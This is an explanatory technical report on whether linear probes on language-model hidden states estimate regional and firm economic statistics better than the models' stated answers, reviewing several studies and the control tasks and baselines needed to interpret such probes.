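Buckmann and colleagues rented an NVIDIA V100 graphics card for less than $0.80 an hour, and Llama 3 8B took about 0.1 seconds per prompt. At that rate, one statistic for every US county takes about five minutes and costs about 7 cents. All nine county statistics take 47 minutes and cost about 63 cents. A compressed version of the model on a desktop processor took 0.9 seconds per prompt, or 47 minutes for one statistic.

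The 25 repeats add no further passes through the language model, because the hidden states stay the same. But they require many small regressions, since choosing $\alpha$ takes 250 fits for each of the 125 training sets, or 31,250 fits per statistic.

Getting a written answer takes longer because the model runs once for every token it writes. Qwen 2.5 32B typically used 8 tokens to answer a question, while QwQ-32B, the version that reasons first, typically used 1,767.

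### Five invented counties

A small example with invented figures shows how the scoring works. The columns give unemployment rates in percent.

| County | True rate | Hidden-state estimate | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| C | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| E | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The hidden-state estimates swap A and B and get the rest of the order right. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.90$.

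The stated answers use only two values, as real answers often do. The two counties at 3.5 share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets the average, 1.5. The three at 4.0 share ranks 3, 4 and 5, so each gets 4. The ranks from A to E are therefore 1.5, 4, 1.5, 4 and 4, while the true ranks are 1 to 5. The ordinary correlation between the two lists is 0.58.

The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss regardless of direction, is 0.56 percentage points for the hidden-state estimates and 1.12 for the stated answers. Giving the true average of 4.4 for all five counties would produce an error of 1.16. The stated answers put the counties in a partly correct order, but they are barely more accurate than repeating the average.

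Both methods do worst on county E. The hidden-state estimates range from 3.1 to 5.2, while the true rates range from 2.8 to 6.7. A ridge penalty produces this kind of narrowing. Someone using these estimates would correctly identify the county with the highest unemployment but underestimate its rate.

### Questions with right and wrong answers

Another way to score the two columns is to count how many pairs of counties each puts in the right order. Five counties make ten pairs. The hidden-state estimates order nine correctly. The stated answers order five correctly, reverse one, and give both counties the same figure in the other four.

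*Inside-Out*, the source of the Volvo bus example, uses a similar count for questions with right and wrong answers. Its score $K_q$ is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so a tie counts as a failure. In that example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct, 0.980, so the pair counted as a failure.

The full definition averages $K_q$ over every way of phrasing the question, to get a score $K$ for the fact. Gekhman and colleagues then say that a model has hidden knowledge of $n$ facts if some internal score $T$, which may use the hidden states, satisfies

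$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_i(T) \;>\; \max_{S}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_i(S) + \Delta$$

where $S$ runs over all scores that use only the model's output probabilities and $\Delta$ is a margin to rule out chance. The internal score has to beat the best output score, not just the probability of writing the answer. In practice nobody can try every output score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the writing probability and the "True" method from the Volvo example, plus a version of the writing probability adjusted for the answer's length. They also used a single phrasing of each question to save computing time.

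They chose questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers because these are hard to guess and have a single answer. They left out questions about capital cities, for example, because a model could sometimes get them right by naming a likely city.

For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled another 1,000. A second language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, compared each answer with the recorded one, because correct answers come in many forms. By their estimate, accepting only exact matches would have missed 60–81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. In 64% of questions the recorded answer wasn't among the samples, so they added it by hand.

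The probe was a logistic regression, which outputs a probability that an answer is correct. It was trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and about 200 more were used to choose which layer to probe. A probe trained on half as many questions performed nearly as well.

They trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly. If the right answers in the training data came from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe might learn to spot familiar questions, which would be useless for ranking several answers to the same question. If the wrong answers were invented, the model would assign most of them a low probability, and the probe could simply learn to track that probability. So they took the wrong answers from the model's own samples.

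The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any of the three output scores for all three models and all four types of question. Its average lead was 40% in relative terms, which is the difference between 0.50 and 0.70, for example. The lead was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but much smaller for Llama 3 8B, because that model was fairly good at judging answers when asked. The probe's lead over the two scores based on writing the answer was considerably larger.

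A probe can only pick from the answers that the model writes, which limits how much it can improve accuracy. Llama's most likely answer was right 22.1% of the time. Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised this to 25.4%. When the researchers added the recorded answer wherever the samples lacked it, accuracy reached 34.5%, but a real user would not have that answer.

*LUMOS* (2026) uses probe scores in a way that is harder to interpret. It trains a similar probe on one right and one wrong answer per question, then reports the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers. A probe that gave 0.9 to every answer, right or wrong, would do well on this measure, but it would fail on a count of the pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one.

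The size of the gap still depends on which output scores the probe is compared with. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the margin between YES and NO scored 0.887 for the small model that answered YES every time, while a probe on its hidden states scored 0.964. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the output already contained almost everything the probe found.

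## How large the gap is for regions, firms and cities

Buckmann and colleagues compare estimates from Llama 3 8B's hidden states with the model's stated answers on 46 statistics. The hidden-state estimates ranked the places or firms more accurately than the stated answers for 39 statistics, equally well for one and less accurately for six. Their rank correlation was 0.18 higher on average, but the difference for individual statistics ranged from 0.15 lower to 0.98 higher.

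### Five sets of public data

The 46 statistics come from five datasets. The last column of the table gives the average lead of the hidden-state estimates over the stated answers.

| Dataset | Cases | Statistics | Main source | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | 3,142 | 9 | Several federal agencies | 0.16 |
| German districts | 401 | 13 | Federal Statistical Office | 0.29 |
| UK districts | 374 | 8 | Office for National Statistics | 0.06 |
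| EU regions | 244 | 7 | Eurostat | 0.16 |
| US listed firms | 1,986 | 9 | Yahoo Finance | 0.17 |

These averages depend heavily on which statistics each dataset contains. The German data include several obscure ones, such as completed housing units per 1,000 inhabitants, while most of the UK ones are familiar, such as house prices and median age. The datasets look more alike when we compare similar statistics. The hidden-state estimates led by 0.11 to 0.14 for measures of income or pay in all four regional datasets, and by 0.14 to 0.27 for GDP per capita. For unemployment, though, they were 0.08 ahead in Germany, 0.05 ahead in the UK, 0.02 behind in US counties and 0.13 behind in EU regions.

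Buckmann and colleagues deliberately used only public data that predate the models' training cutoff, so that they could check for exact recall. They left it to future work to test whether the results hold for private data, which are less likely to appear in training text.

### Results for individual statistics

The table shows some of the rank correlations, ordered from the largest lead for the hidden-state estimates to the largest lead for the stated answers.

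| Statistic | Hidden-state estimate | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries per 100,000 people (EU) | 0.55 | -0.43 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people (US counties) | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio (firms) | 0.60 | -0.03 |
| School leavers qualified for university (Germany) | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people (Germany) | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Mortgages 90+ days delinquent (US counties) | 0.70 | 0.41 |
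| Return on assets (firms) | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Two-bedroom rent (US counties) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Total assets (firms) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Average house price (UK) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate (US counties) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Population (US counties) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Price-to-book ratio (firms) | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Unemployment rate (EU) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Life expectancy (EU) | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If the true figures and the estimates both followed bell-shaped distributions, a rank correlation of 0.70 would mean that about 75% of pairs of places were in the right order. A correlation of 0.41 would mean about 64%, and 0.03 about 51%, where guessing would give 50%. So the probe gets roughly one extra pair in every nine right for arrears, and roughly one in every four for the number of businesses.

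The hidden-state estimates did better than the stated answers on average for 39 statistics. For 35 of these, they did better in all 25 repeats, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky split of the data. For the other four, the average difference is small, such as 0.01 for the population of EU regions. The hidden-state estimates did worse on average for six statistics, but the difference for one of them, US county unemployment, is also too small to matter. Their score there ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 across the repeats, and the stated answers scored 0.65.

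The other five deficits are more consistent. Two are for population, in US counties and UK districts. For US counties, the probe's generalised estimates are compared with many figures that the model recalls. Two more are for life expectancy and unemployment in EU regions, where the test may put the probe at a particular disadvantage. The grouped test keeps countries apart, so the probe has to estimate unemployment in Spanish regions, for example, without training on any Spanish labels. The model's stated answers can still draw on whatever its training text contained about Spain.

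The last deficit, for the price-to-book ratio, is harder to explain. Neither method estimates this ratio well, and the deficit disappears when measured by ordinary correlation, which is 0.14 for the hidden-state estimates and 0.12 for the stated answers.

The burglary figures are also odd because regions with higher stated rates tended to have lower recorded ones. This reversal appears only in the rank correlation, which is -0.43, while the ordinary correlation is -0.01. Buckmann and colleagues don't explain it. One possible explanation is that official burglary rates partly reflect how readily people report burglaries and how thoroughly the police record them, so a model that relied on a country's reputation for crime could get the order backwards.

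Across all 46 statistics, the hidden-state estimates have the higher ordinary correlation for 38 and the lower one for eight.

### Familiar and obscure statistics

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest for less common statistics. We can see this clearly if we group the 46 statistics by how well the stated answers did and average the scores within each group.

| Rank correlation of the stated answers | Number of statistics | Hidden-state estimate (average) | Stated answer (average) |
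|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 27 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Below 0.2 | 8 | 0.53 | -0.05 |

Both methods do worse on the harder statistics, but the stated answers get worse much faster. In the bottom group, the stated answers give no useful information about the order, while the hidden-state estimates still average 0.53. The hidden-state estimates lead by more than 0.5 on seven statistics, all in this group. The group's eighth statistic, total investments per employee in German districts, is the only one where both methods failed, with 0.12 for the hidden-state estimates and -0.05 for the stated answers.

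Sorting by the stated answers exaggerates the pattern a little, because some statistics fall in the bottom group partly because their stated answers were poor by chance, which also widens the gap. This effect is unlikely to explain a difference between 0.01 and 0.58.

The link with rarity is less direct. Buckmann and colleagues judged which statistics were "less common" without counting how often each appears in text. Their judgement fits most of the examples, since people write about population and unemployment far more than about business registrations. It fits GDP per capita less well, because that is one of the most familiar economic statistics, yet the stated answers scored between 0.42 and 0.50 in all four regional datasets. The important factor is probably how often text gives a statistic for that particular kind of place, and people mostly quote GDP per capita for countries.

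### A few answers repeated many times

Llama 3 8B repeats a few values for county after county. It gives several different values for a statistic in most states, so it isn't just using one value per state, but there are usually far fewer of these than true values.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in an earlier study, *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, when they asked for the mining output of 245 Chinese cities. The answer was 50 for 176 of them and 5 for another 54, so two round numbers made up 94% of the replies.

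Repetition doesn't have to ruin a ranking. Suppose a model sorted counties perfectly into $k$ groups of equal size, from lowest to highest, and gave every county in a group the same figure. Its rank correlation with the true figures would be

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k^2}}$$

With only two equal groups, the best possible score is already 0.87. Repeated answers lower it more when most counties get the same one. If the model gives a high figure to a share $p$ of counties and a low figure to the rest, the best possible score is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. That falls to 0.38 when only 5% of counties get the high figure, even if they are exactly the right 5%.

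A model can score low because it gives nearly every place the same answer, as it did for hospital beds in German districts, or because it gives several answers but assigns them to the wrong places. Buckmann and colleagues don't separate these two causes for US counties.

Li and colleagues treat frequent round numbers as a sign that a model lacks the information. They found a second sign, which is that answers vary widely when the same question is asked 100 times. The answers for COVID-19 deaths in Los Angeles barely changed, while those for mining output in Tianjin varied widely, and the model's figures were much better for COVID-19 than for mining. Their conclusion that it is obvious when a model doesn't know is too strong for the county data. The stated arrears rates also bunch on a few values, but their rank correlation of 0.41 shows that they carry some information about which counties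 have more arrears.

### Comparing counties within a state

A method that gave every county its state's average could score well across the whole country, because states differ a lot in income, rent and health, but it would be useless for comparing counties in the same state. Buckmann and colleagues therefore also computed the rank correlation within each state that has at least 50 counties. They left out arrears, because no state had 50 counties with a recorded rate.

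For every remaining statistic except population, the hidden-state estimates did better than the stated answers in most states. Buckmann and colleagues plot these results without listing the numbers, so the size of the typical lead within a state isn't known. But the results do rule out the possibility that the whole gap comes from the probe placing states in a better order. And because no state's counties appear in both the training and test data, the probe can't have learned the differences between a state's counties from their own figures. The test doesn't show whether the model holds those differences or the probe infers them from similar counties elsewhere.

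### Models from 1 to 70 billion parameters

Buckmann and colleagues repeated the US county and firm tests on three other models: Llama 3.2 1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 70B. They used the last layer of each model because the models have different numbers of layers.

The hidden-state estimates improved with each increase in model size. The stated answers also improved, but less consistently. The gap between them was widest for the two smallest models. The 70B model gave better figures than the 8B model by both methods, but the gap was nearly the same, averaging 0.16 over the 18 statistics for both models.

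The average gap of 0.16 is larger than the gap for a typical statistic. Llama 3 8B has the same average at layer 25, but two statistics, the number of businesses and the cost-to-revenue ratio, account for 44% of it. Without those two, the average gap would be 0.10. For a common statistic, a probe on a model of this size is likely to help much less than the 0.16 average implies.

The test of the 70B model also used two versions of the model. The stated answers came from the full model on a commercial hosting service, but the hidden states came from a heavily compressed copy, because the full model would not fit on the researchers' graphics cards. Compression usually makes a model slightly worse, so it probably lowered the probe's score and made the gap look smaller than it was.

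Four models are also too few to establish a trend with size. Phi-3-mini has a different developer and different training data, and its probe used 25 PCA components instead of the full hidden states. The results for Qwen 2.5 32B, from Alibaba, show that the gap isn't limited to Llama and Phi. In samples of 500 counties or firms per statistic, its hidden-state estimates were more accurate than its stated answers on most of the 18 statistics, and they were also more accurate than the answers of the related model that reasons before answering.

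### An earlier study of cities and districts

Li and colleagues compared hidden states with stated answers a year before the Bank of England published its paper. Of their 41 tasks, 28 were mostly about cities, such as air pollution in 749 European cities, energy use in 331 Chinese cities and patents in 487 cities worldwide. The other 13 were about districts within US cities and included taxi trips, crime and calls to 311, the phone line for non-emergency complaints.

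For each task, they compared four methods:

- **Direct question.** The model gives the figure for each city.
- **Hidden-state features.** The researchers take the model's last layer for the same prompt and reduce it to 32 numbers per city. An ordinary machine-learning model then learns to predict the true figures from these numbers.
- **Named features.** The language model first suggests what might affect the figure, then scores each city on each factor, usually from 0 to 10. For nitrogen dioxide, the factors included traffic, population density and green space. A machine-learning model again learns to predict the true figures, this time from the scores.
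- **Mean baseline.** Every city gets the average of the known figures.

They used Llama 3.1 8B for all three methods that need a model. They also tried the direct question and the named features on GPT-4o, whose hidden states OpenAI does not make available. The measure was the root mean squared error, so lower is better. These are the numbers of tasks in which each method beat the mean baseline or did worse:

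| Model and method | Better | Worse | Tied | No usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct question | 2 | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hidden-state features | 29 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, named features | 31 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, direct question | 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, named features | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking Llama 3.1 8B for the figures nearly always gave a larger error than guessing the average every time. One of the two exceptions was COVID-19 deaths in US counties, where the model's error was 2,783 against 2,785 for the average. Estimates from the model's hidden states had a lower error than its direct answers in 28 of the 29 tasks where asking directly worked at all.

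This gap looks much wider than the one in the Bank of England study, but the two studies score the answers differently. A model that gets every figure wrong by the same factor still has a perfect rank correlation, but its squared error can be very large. For carbon emissions, Llama's direct answers had an error 28 times that of the mean baseline, which suggests a confusion of units or a few wild replies. Some of these answers might have scored reasonably well on rank correlation. The mean baseline and both feature methods also learn the right general level from the known figures, which the model isn't given when it is asked directly.

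Comparing the hidden-state features with the mean baseline is fairer, but 29 wins out of 41 still overstates how much the features help. Li and colleagues tried six kinds of machine-learning model, including linear regression and random forests, and reported the best result for each task. One of six attempts will often do well partly by luck, and the baseline had only one attempt. The risk is greatest in the smallest tasks, such as the one on crime in 41 districts of Washington, DC.

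Several of the wins are also tiny. For taxi drop-offs in New York, the error was 1.78 with hidden-state features and 1.79 with the baseline. When Li and colleagues ran the hidden-state method three times on New York's 311 calls, the error ranged from 1.81 to 1.97, so a 0.01 difference on a similar scale could easily reverse in another run. But in about half of the 29 wins, the hidden-state features cut the error by roughly 10% or more. These include all five tasks on traffic speed, travel time and access to public transport in cities around the world.

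The cross-validation may also have been easier. Li and colleagues used five folds but don't mention keeping cities from the same country or province in the same fold, whereas the Bank of England study did group its regions this way.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the named features, which require no access to hidden states, had a lower error than the hidden-state features in 18 tasks and a higher error in 23. Li and colleagues call this a tie. So a model that can't state a usable figure for a city can often write down related information that predicts the figure about as well as its hidden states do. Someone who asks the model for the right things can therefore get at least part of the information the probe uses.

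Asking a model directly is still more accurate than using the features it names when the model can recall the figures. For average home values in 200 US cities, GPT-4o's direct answers had about a tenth of the error of the mean baseline, while the features it named reduced the baseline error by less than a quarter. Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers were less accurate than the baseline.

Li and colleagues found no benefit from a larger model on the 311 calls in New York, where hidden-state features from Llama 3.1 70B had errors between 1.89 and 1.98, no better than those from the 8B model. This result conflicts with the Bank of England study, where larger models did steadily better. However, it comes from a single task with 177 districts, and reducing each hidden state to 32 numbers may discard any extra information from the larger model.

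### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the county and firm tests on open-weight models released in 2026. All the models in the Bank of England study except the reasoning model date from 2024, and Buckmann and colleagues left the largest open models of that period, Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek V3, to future work. Stated answers have probably improved since then, at least for figures that appear often in training text. It is not known whether the hidden-state estimates have improved as much, so the size of the gap in current models is also unknown.

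The closest work from 2026, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, has a similar title but a different subject. It uses ridge regression to predict the size of a number from the hidden state of the number's last token. The number is already in the prompt, so the method tests how the model represents that number. It can't show whether the model has any information about a county's arrears rate.

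Later work on regions has mostly used named features. *GeoReg* (2025) uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to help choose features for a ridge regression that estimates regional GDP, population and the share of highly educated people. It covers 229 districts in South Korea, 65 provinces in Vietnam and 25 in Cambodia, and learns from only three or five known figures. It did better than giving the model a few examples and asking for the figure, and better than a language model fine-tuned on addresses and nearby places. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so the comparison includes no estimates from hidden states.

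## Does the model hold the figure, or does the probe work it out?

The estimates from the model's hidden states could be more accurate than its stated answers for either of two reasons. The model may hold something close to Orange County's arrears rate, either memorised or estimated, but not state it when asked. Or it may hold only general facts, such as that the county is large, coastal and expensive, and the probe may work out the figure from these, having learned from other counties' true figures how such facts relate to arrears.

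If the model holds the figure, a better prompt or extra training might bring it out without anyone having to collect true figures first. If the probe infers it, someone has to supply true figures for similar places, and the estimates will probably be worst for places that differ from their peers, such as a rich county whose main employer has just closed. Buckmann and colleagues attribute their estimates to the model's generalised knowledge of places and firms, which fits both explanations.

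### What the labels give the probe

The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on up to 2,500 true figures, while the model gets none when it writes an answer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes the same imbalance in a grammar task. A probe can learn from labelled examples which direction in the space of hidden states separates singular from plural subjects, but the model's own output has to use the one direction that separates its two answer words.

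Some of what labels provide has little to do with the places themselves. They show the probe the right unit, the general level of the figures and how much they vary. This matters a lot for squared errors. If $x_i$ are the estimates, $y_i$ the true figures, $s_x$ and $s_y$ their standard deviations and $r$ the ordinary correlation, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-y_i)^2 = (\bar x-\bar y)^2 + (s_x - r s_y)^2 + (1-r^2)\,s_y^2$$

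The three parts come from a wrong level, a wrong spread and a weak relationship with the true values. Anyone who has labels can remove the level and spread errors by rescaling the estimates, without learning anything about individual places.

In the earlier example of five invented counties, the stated answers have a mean squared error of 1.90, of which 0.36 comes from the level, 0.28 from the spread and 1.26 from the weak relationship. The hidden-state estimates have an error of 0.55. Rescaling the stated answers with the same labels would remove the level and spread errors, which make up nearly half of the probe's lead. The city study by Li and colleagues has this problem, because it scored unscaled answers by squared error.

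A unit or level error that affects every answer equally can't explain the Bank of England gap, because it doesn't change the rank correlation. Unit errors in only some answers do change the order, so they could still explain part of the 0.13 lead for total assets.

Someone with labels could also find that the stated answers are negatively correlated with the true figures, as they were for burglaries in EU regions, and reverse the answers' ranking. That would change the rank correlation from -0.43 to 0.43 and shrink the lead of the hidden-state estimates from 0.98 to 0.12.

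The more important advantage is that the probe learns from labels which features of a hidden state go with high arrears, and how strongly. Using rank correlation doesn't remove this advantage. The probe was already slightly ahead with only 25 labels, which limits how complicated a relationship it can have learned from them. But a simple contrast between rich and poor places might be enough to predict many of these statistics.

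Buckmann and colleagues also trained a small neural network without any true figures for the statistic they wanted to estimate. They used the model's own stated answers for that statistic and true figures for the others in the dataset. The network's estimates were better than the stated answers almost every time, by 0.07 on average, so at least part of the improvement doesn't depend on true figures for the target. This is probably because the network pools the stated answers for similar places, so that some of their errors cancel out. The result is evidence that the model's own output contains more information than any single answer, but the network still had true figures for other statistics in the same places.

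### Prompts that leave out the statistic

For most of the firm statistics, the probe did just as well with the generic prompt as with the full one. The generic prompt doesn't ask for any particular statistic, so the probe's information can only come from the model's general description of the firm.

The result suggests that the probe infers the figure, but doesn't prove it. A model could store a firm's total assets along with its name and retrieve the figure whenever the name appears, much as Gurnee and Tegmark could read a location from a place's name alone. But the probe probably isn't using a stored copy of the official figure, because its estimates don't match exact values even where the model can recall them.

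For regions, the full prompt worked better, so naming the statistic helps. The model may start to estimate arrears when asked for them. Or words like "mortgages" and "delinquent" may make facts about housing and debt more prominent in the hidden state, which would make arrears easier to estimate with the probe. Using the probe to estimate arrears from a prompt that names a related statistic, such as rent, could separate these explanations. If that worked as well as the prompt about arrears, the topic would matter more than the figure requested. Buckmann and colleagues report no such test.

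### Probes that fail on other statistics and countries

If the model recorded its estimates in a common form, with the same direction running from low to high for every statistic, a probe could learn this form from some statistics and use it on a new one. Buckmann and colleagues tested this by leaving out one statistic at a time and training on the rest. They put all the statistics on the same scale and used a two-layer neural network, in case the common form was too complicated for a linear probe.

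The network's estimates were more accurate than the stated answers for some statistics but less accurate for most. A linear model gave similar results. This is a weak performance, given that the network had already trained on other true figures for the places in the test. In a second experiment, a model was trained on a statistic in some countries and then used to estimate it in another. For example, a model trained on British and European unemployment was used to estimate American unemployment. These estimates were also less accurate than the stated answers on average, sometimes by a wide margin.

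The probes' failure to transfer between statistics is compatible with a model that holds the figures, because the model might keep each statistic along its own direction, and weights for rent would then be useless for arrears. Their failure to transfer between countries is harder to explain this way, because the statistic stays the same, but we would expect it if the probes had learned local relationships. For example, city living might go with high unemployment in one country and low unemployment in another, and a probe trained in the first would then rank places in the second badly.

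Even so, the failure doesn't show that the model lacks the figure. American and European place names may produce hidden states that differ in other ways, and those differences could make a probe fail even if the figure is there. Probes do carry over from larger areas to smaller ones in the same country. After training on US states, for example, they ranked counties better than the model's stated answers did on most statistics. This fits both explanations, since neither the relationships nor the way the model represents places should change much between a state and its counties.

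### What a name gives away

A probe can learn a good deal from a place's name without using a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each name and fitted a ridge regression to Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places.

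The word vectors explained 50–59% of the variance in latitude and longitude, compared with about 87% for the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. Part of the difference arises because two places with the same name have the same averaged word vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These explained 79%, compared with about 90% for Llama 2 on the same places.

Most of this accuracy comes from putting places in the right country. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its true country would explain 96–97% of the variance. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama's hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the country, and a probe on the remainder explained at most 1%. The remainder still carried some information about where places lie within a country, but that adds little to accuracy worldwide. When Barenholtz held out a continent, every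 method did worse than guessing that continent's average position.

Word vectors can't answer questions, so nobody would take these results as evidence that the vectors contain figures they fail to state. Barenholtz also cites earlier studies that predicted the population and GDP of countries and cities from word vectors. If word vectors ranked US counties by arrears as well as hidden states do, it would be hard to argue that the probe had uncovered a figure the model was failing to state. No one appears to have tried this on the Bank of England data. Llama 2 did outperform the word vectors on locations, so the hidden states might well do better on arrears too.

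The county results can't come from sorting by state alone, because the hidden-state estimates also did better within most large states. But holding out whole states can still leak information, since counties on opposite sides of a state line are often similar. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) used a stricter split for city data, testing probes on spatial blocks that keep neighbouring areas together.

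The probe could more easily have relied on sector averages for firms, because Buckmann and colleagues allowed firms from the same sector to appear in both the training and test data. If a share $\eta^2$ of the variance in firms' ranks lies between sectors, giving every firm its sector's average would produce a correlation of about $\eta$. If that share were 36%, the correlation would be about 0.60, the same as the hidden-state estimates scored for the cost-to-revenue ratio. The paper doesn't report the share, so we can't tell how much of the 0.60 comes from sector averages. We would need the correlations within each sector to find out.

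### Central-bank sentences, birds and noise

Even a probe that predicts real data may not respond to what its users care about. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give an example using FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify Federal Reserve sentences as hawkish (favouring higher interest rates), dovish or neutral. They ran sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences through it, reduced the hidden states to 128 principal components, and fitted ridge regressions to predict US inflation and Treasury yields.

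The probes found some signal, and those on later layers mostly had slightly smaller errors. Altmeyer and colleagues also compared the probes with simple forecasts based only on each series' past values. The probes had lower average errors for most series, but the differences were not statistically significant, so recent inflation was roughly as good a predictor as the model's hidden states.

They then wrote four sets of sentences, about rising prices, falling prices, rising numbers of birds and falling numbers of birds. One of the bird sentences was about the need to bring the number of doves back to target to avoid "dovelation territory". To find what the probe would predict without a sentence, they fed it random numbers in place of the 128 components and averaged its predictions.

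Compared with this noise level, the probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices and lower inflation for sentences about falling prices. It did the same for the sentences about birds, though less strongly. Altmeyer and colleagues concluded that the probe's success on real data was not evidence that the model understood the economy.

The test shows that this probe relied at least partly on the language of rising and falling. It doesn't rule out that the model has information about inflation, because the bird sentences copied the phrasing of central banks and the probe was trained only on central-bank text, where it never had to distinguish prices from birds.

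A similar test for counties would apply a probe trained on arrears prompts, without retraining, to prompts about the number of doves in each county. If its estimates still followed the arrears rates, the probe would have to be using general facts about the counties. The generic prompt comes close to this test, but Buckmann and colleagues trained separate probes for it.

### Control tasks

*Excess Separability* (2026) explains in its summary of earlier work that a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a widely used baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wanted to know whether probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, were detecting grammar in the hidden states or just memorising which words were nouns.

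For their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. The hidden states can't contain these made-up labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of its own did almost the same on the real task, at 97.3%, but it could memorise much more and got 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

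*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, contrary to what had been assumed. Accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so the hidden states also affect how easily a probe can memorise words.

The original control task has a more basic problem with economic data, because it relies on the same words appearing in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible control score is the share of test words that also appear in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Each county appears only once, and grouped cross-validation puts it in either the training or the test data. A probe trained on shuffled arrears rates would therefore score close to zero on new counties, however good it was at memorising. Shuffling would reveal a coding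 mistake that let test figures into the training data, but we would learn little else from it.

Shuffling labels within groups is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will reach the right answer from a given point in its reasoning. Success rates vary with position, so a probe might score well by recognising the position alone. The control shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link with individual cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes scored 0.284 higher than these controls on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

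For arrears, a researcher could shuffle the true rates among the counties within each training state, train a probe on the shuffled rates, and test it on the true rates in other states. This probe could still learn that poor states have more arrears, and might apply this to poor counties elsewhere, but it couldn't learn anything from differences between counties in the same state. Its score would show how much of the normal probe's accuracy comes from state averages alone.

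None of these control tasks can show whether the probe infers the figure from general facts. Their labels are random, so a probe can't predict them from a county's wealth or industries. A probe could therefore pass every control task and still estimate arrears from the county's wealth.

### A baseline of public facts

A more direct test would give those general facts to an ordinary regression. The regression would predict each county's arrears from a few public figures alone, such as population, income, education and the share of people living in towns. It would use the same labels and the same split between training and test states as the probe.

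If a model using only a handful of public figures predicted arrears as well as the probe, the hidden states would be adding nothing beyond those figures. If the probe did better, the hidden states would contain more information, but it could still be general facts missing from the list, such as the main local employers. A stricter test would predict arrears from the public figures and train the probe only on the remaining errors. If the probe could predict those errors in US states left out of its training, it would have found information about arrears that the public figures lack. Buckmann and colleagues don't report either comparison for their main results. Their closest experiment is on filling in missing values, where hidden states improved on predictions from a county's other statistics.

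*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* argues for a broader baseline that includes everything someone could get without access to the model's internals. In its main test of logical reasoning, the probe scored 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a simple measure of shared words and 0.64 for a separate text model applied to the same statements, so the wording alone couldn't explain the probe's success. When models wrote free-form answers, though, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new kinds of question. For economic figures, the equivalent baseline could be fitted to the same labels as the probe, using the stated figure, how much it varies when someone repeats the question, and the model's answers about related statistics.

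These comparisons should also use the same version of the model throughout. The results for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B don't do this, because the hidden states came from compressed copies and the stated answers came from the uncompressed models. Compression is unlikely to have created the gap, but strictly speaking, results from two versions can't show what a single version holds but leaves out of its answers.

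### A checklist of controls

For firms, the evidence so far seems to fit better with the probe working out the figure than with the model holding it. The question is more open for regions, because naming the statistic improves the estimates and they hold up within states. Nobody appears to have run the most informative tests on these data.

| Control | What it rules out or reveals | Use on economic data |
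|---|---|---|
| Score by rank | Gaps caused by one wrong unit or level for all answers | Buckmann and colleagues, all datasets |
| Rescale or reverse the stated answers using the probe's labels | Gaps caused by a wrong level, spread or direction | None found |
| Hold out whole groups | Copying the average of a state, country or sector from the labels | Regions, but not firms |
| Measure correlation within groups | Success from sorting places or firms into broad groups | US counties, but not firms |
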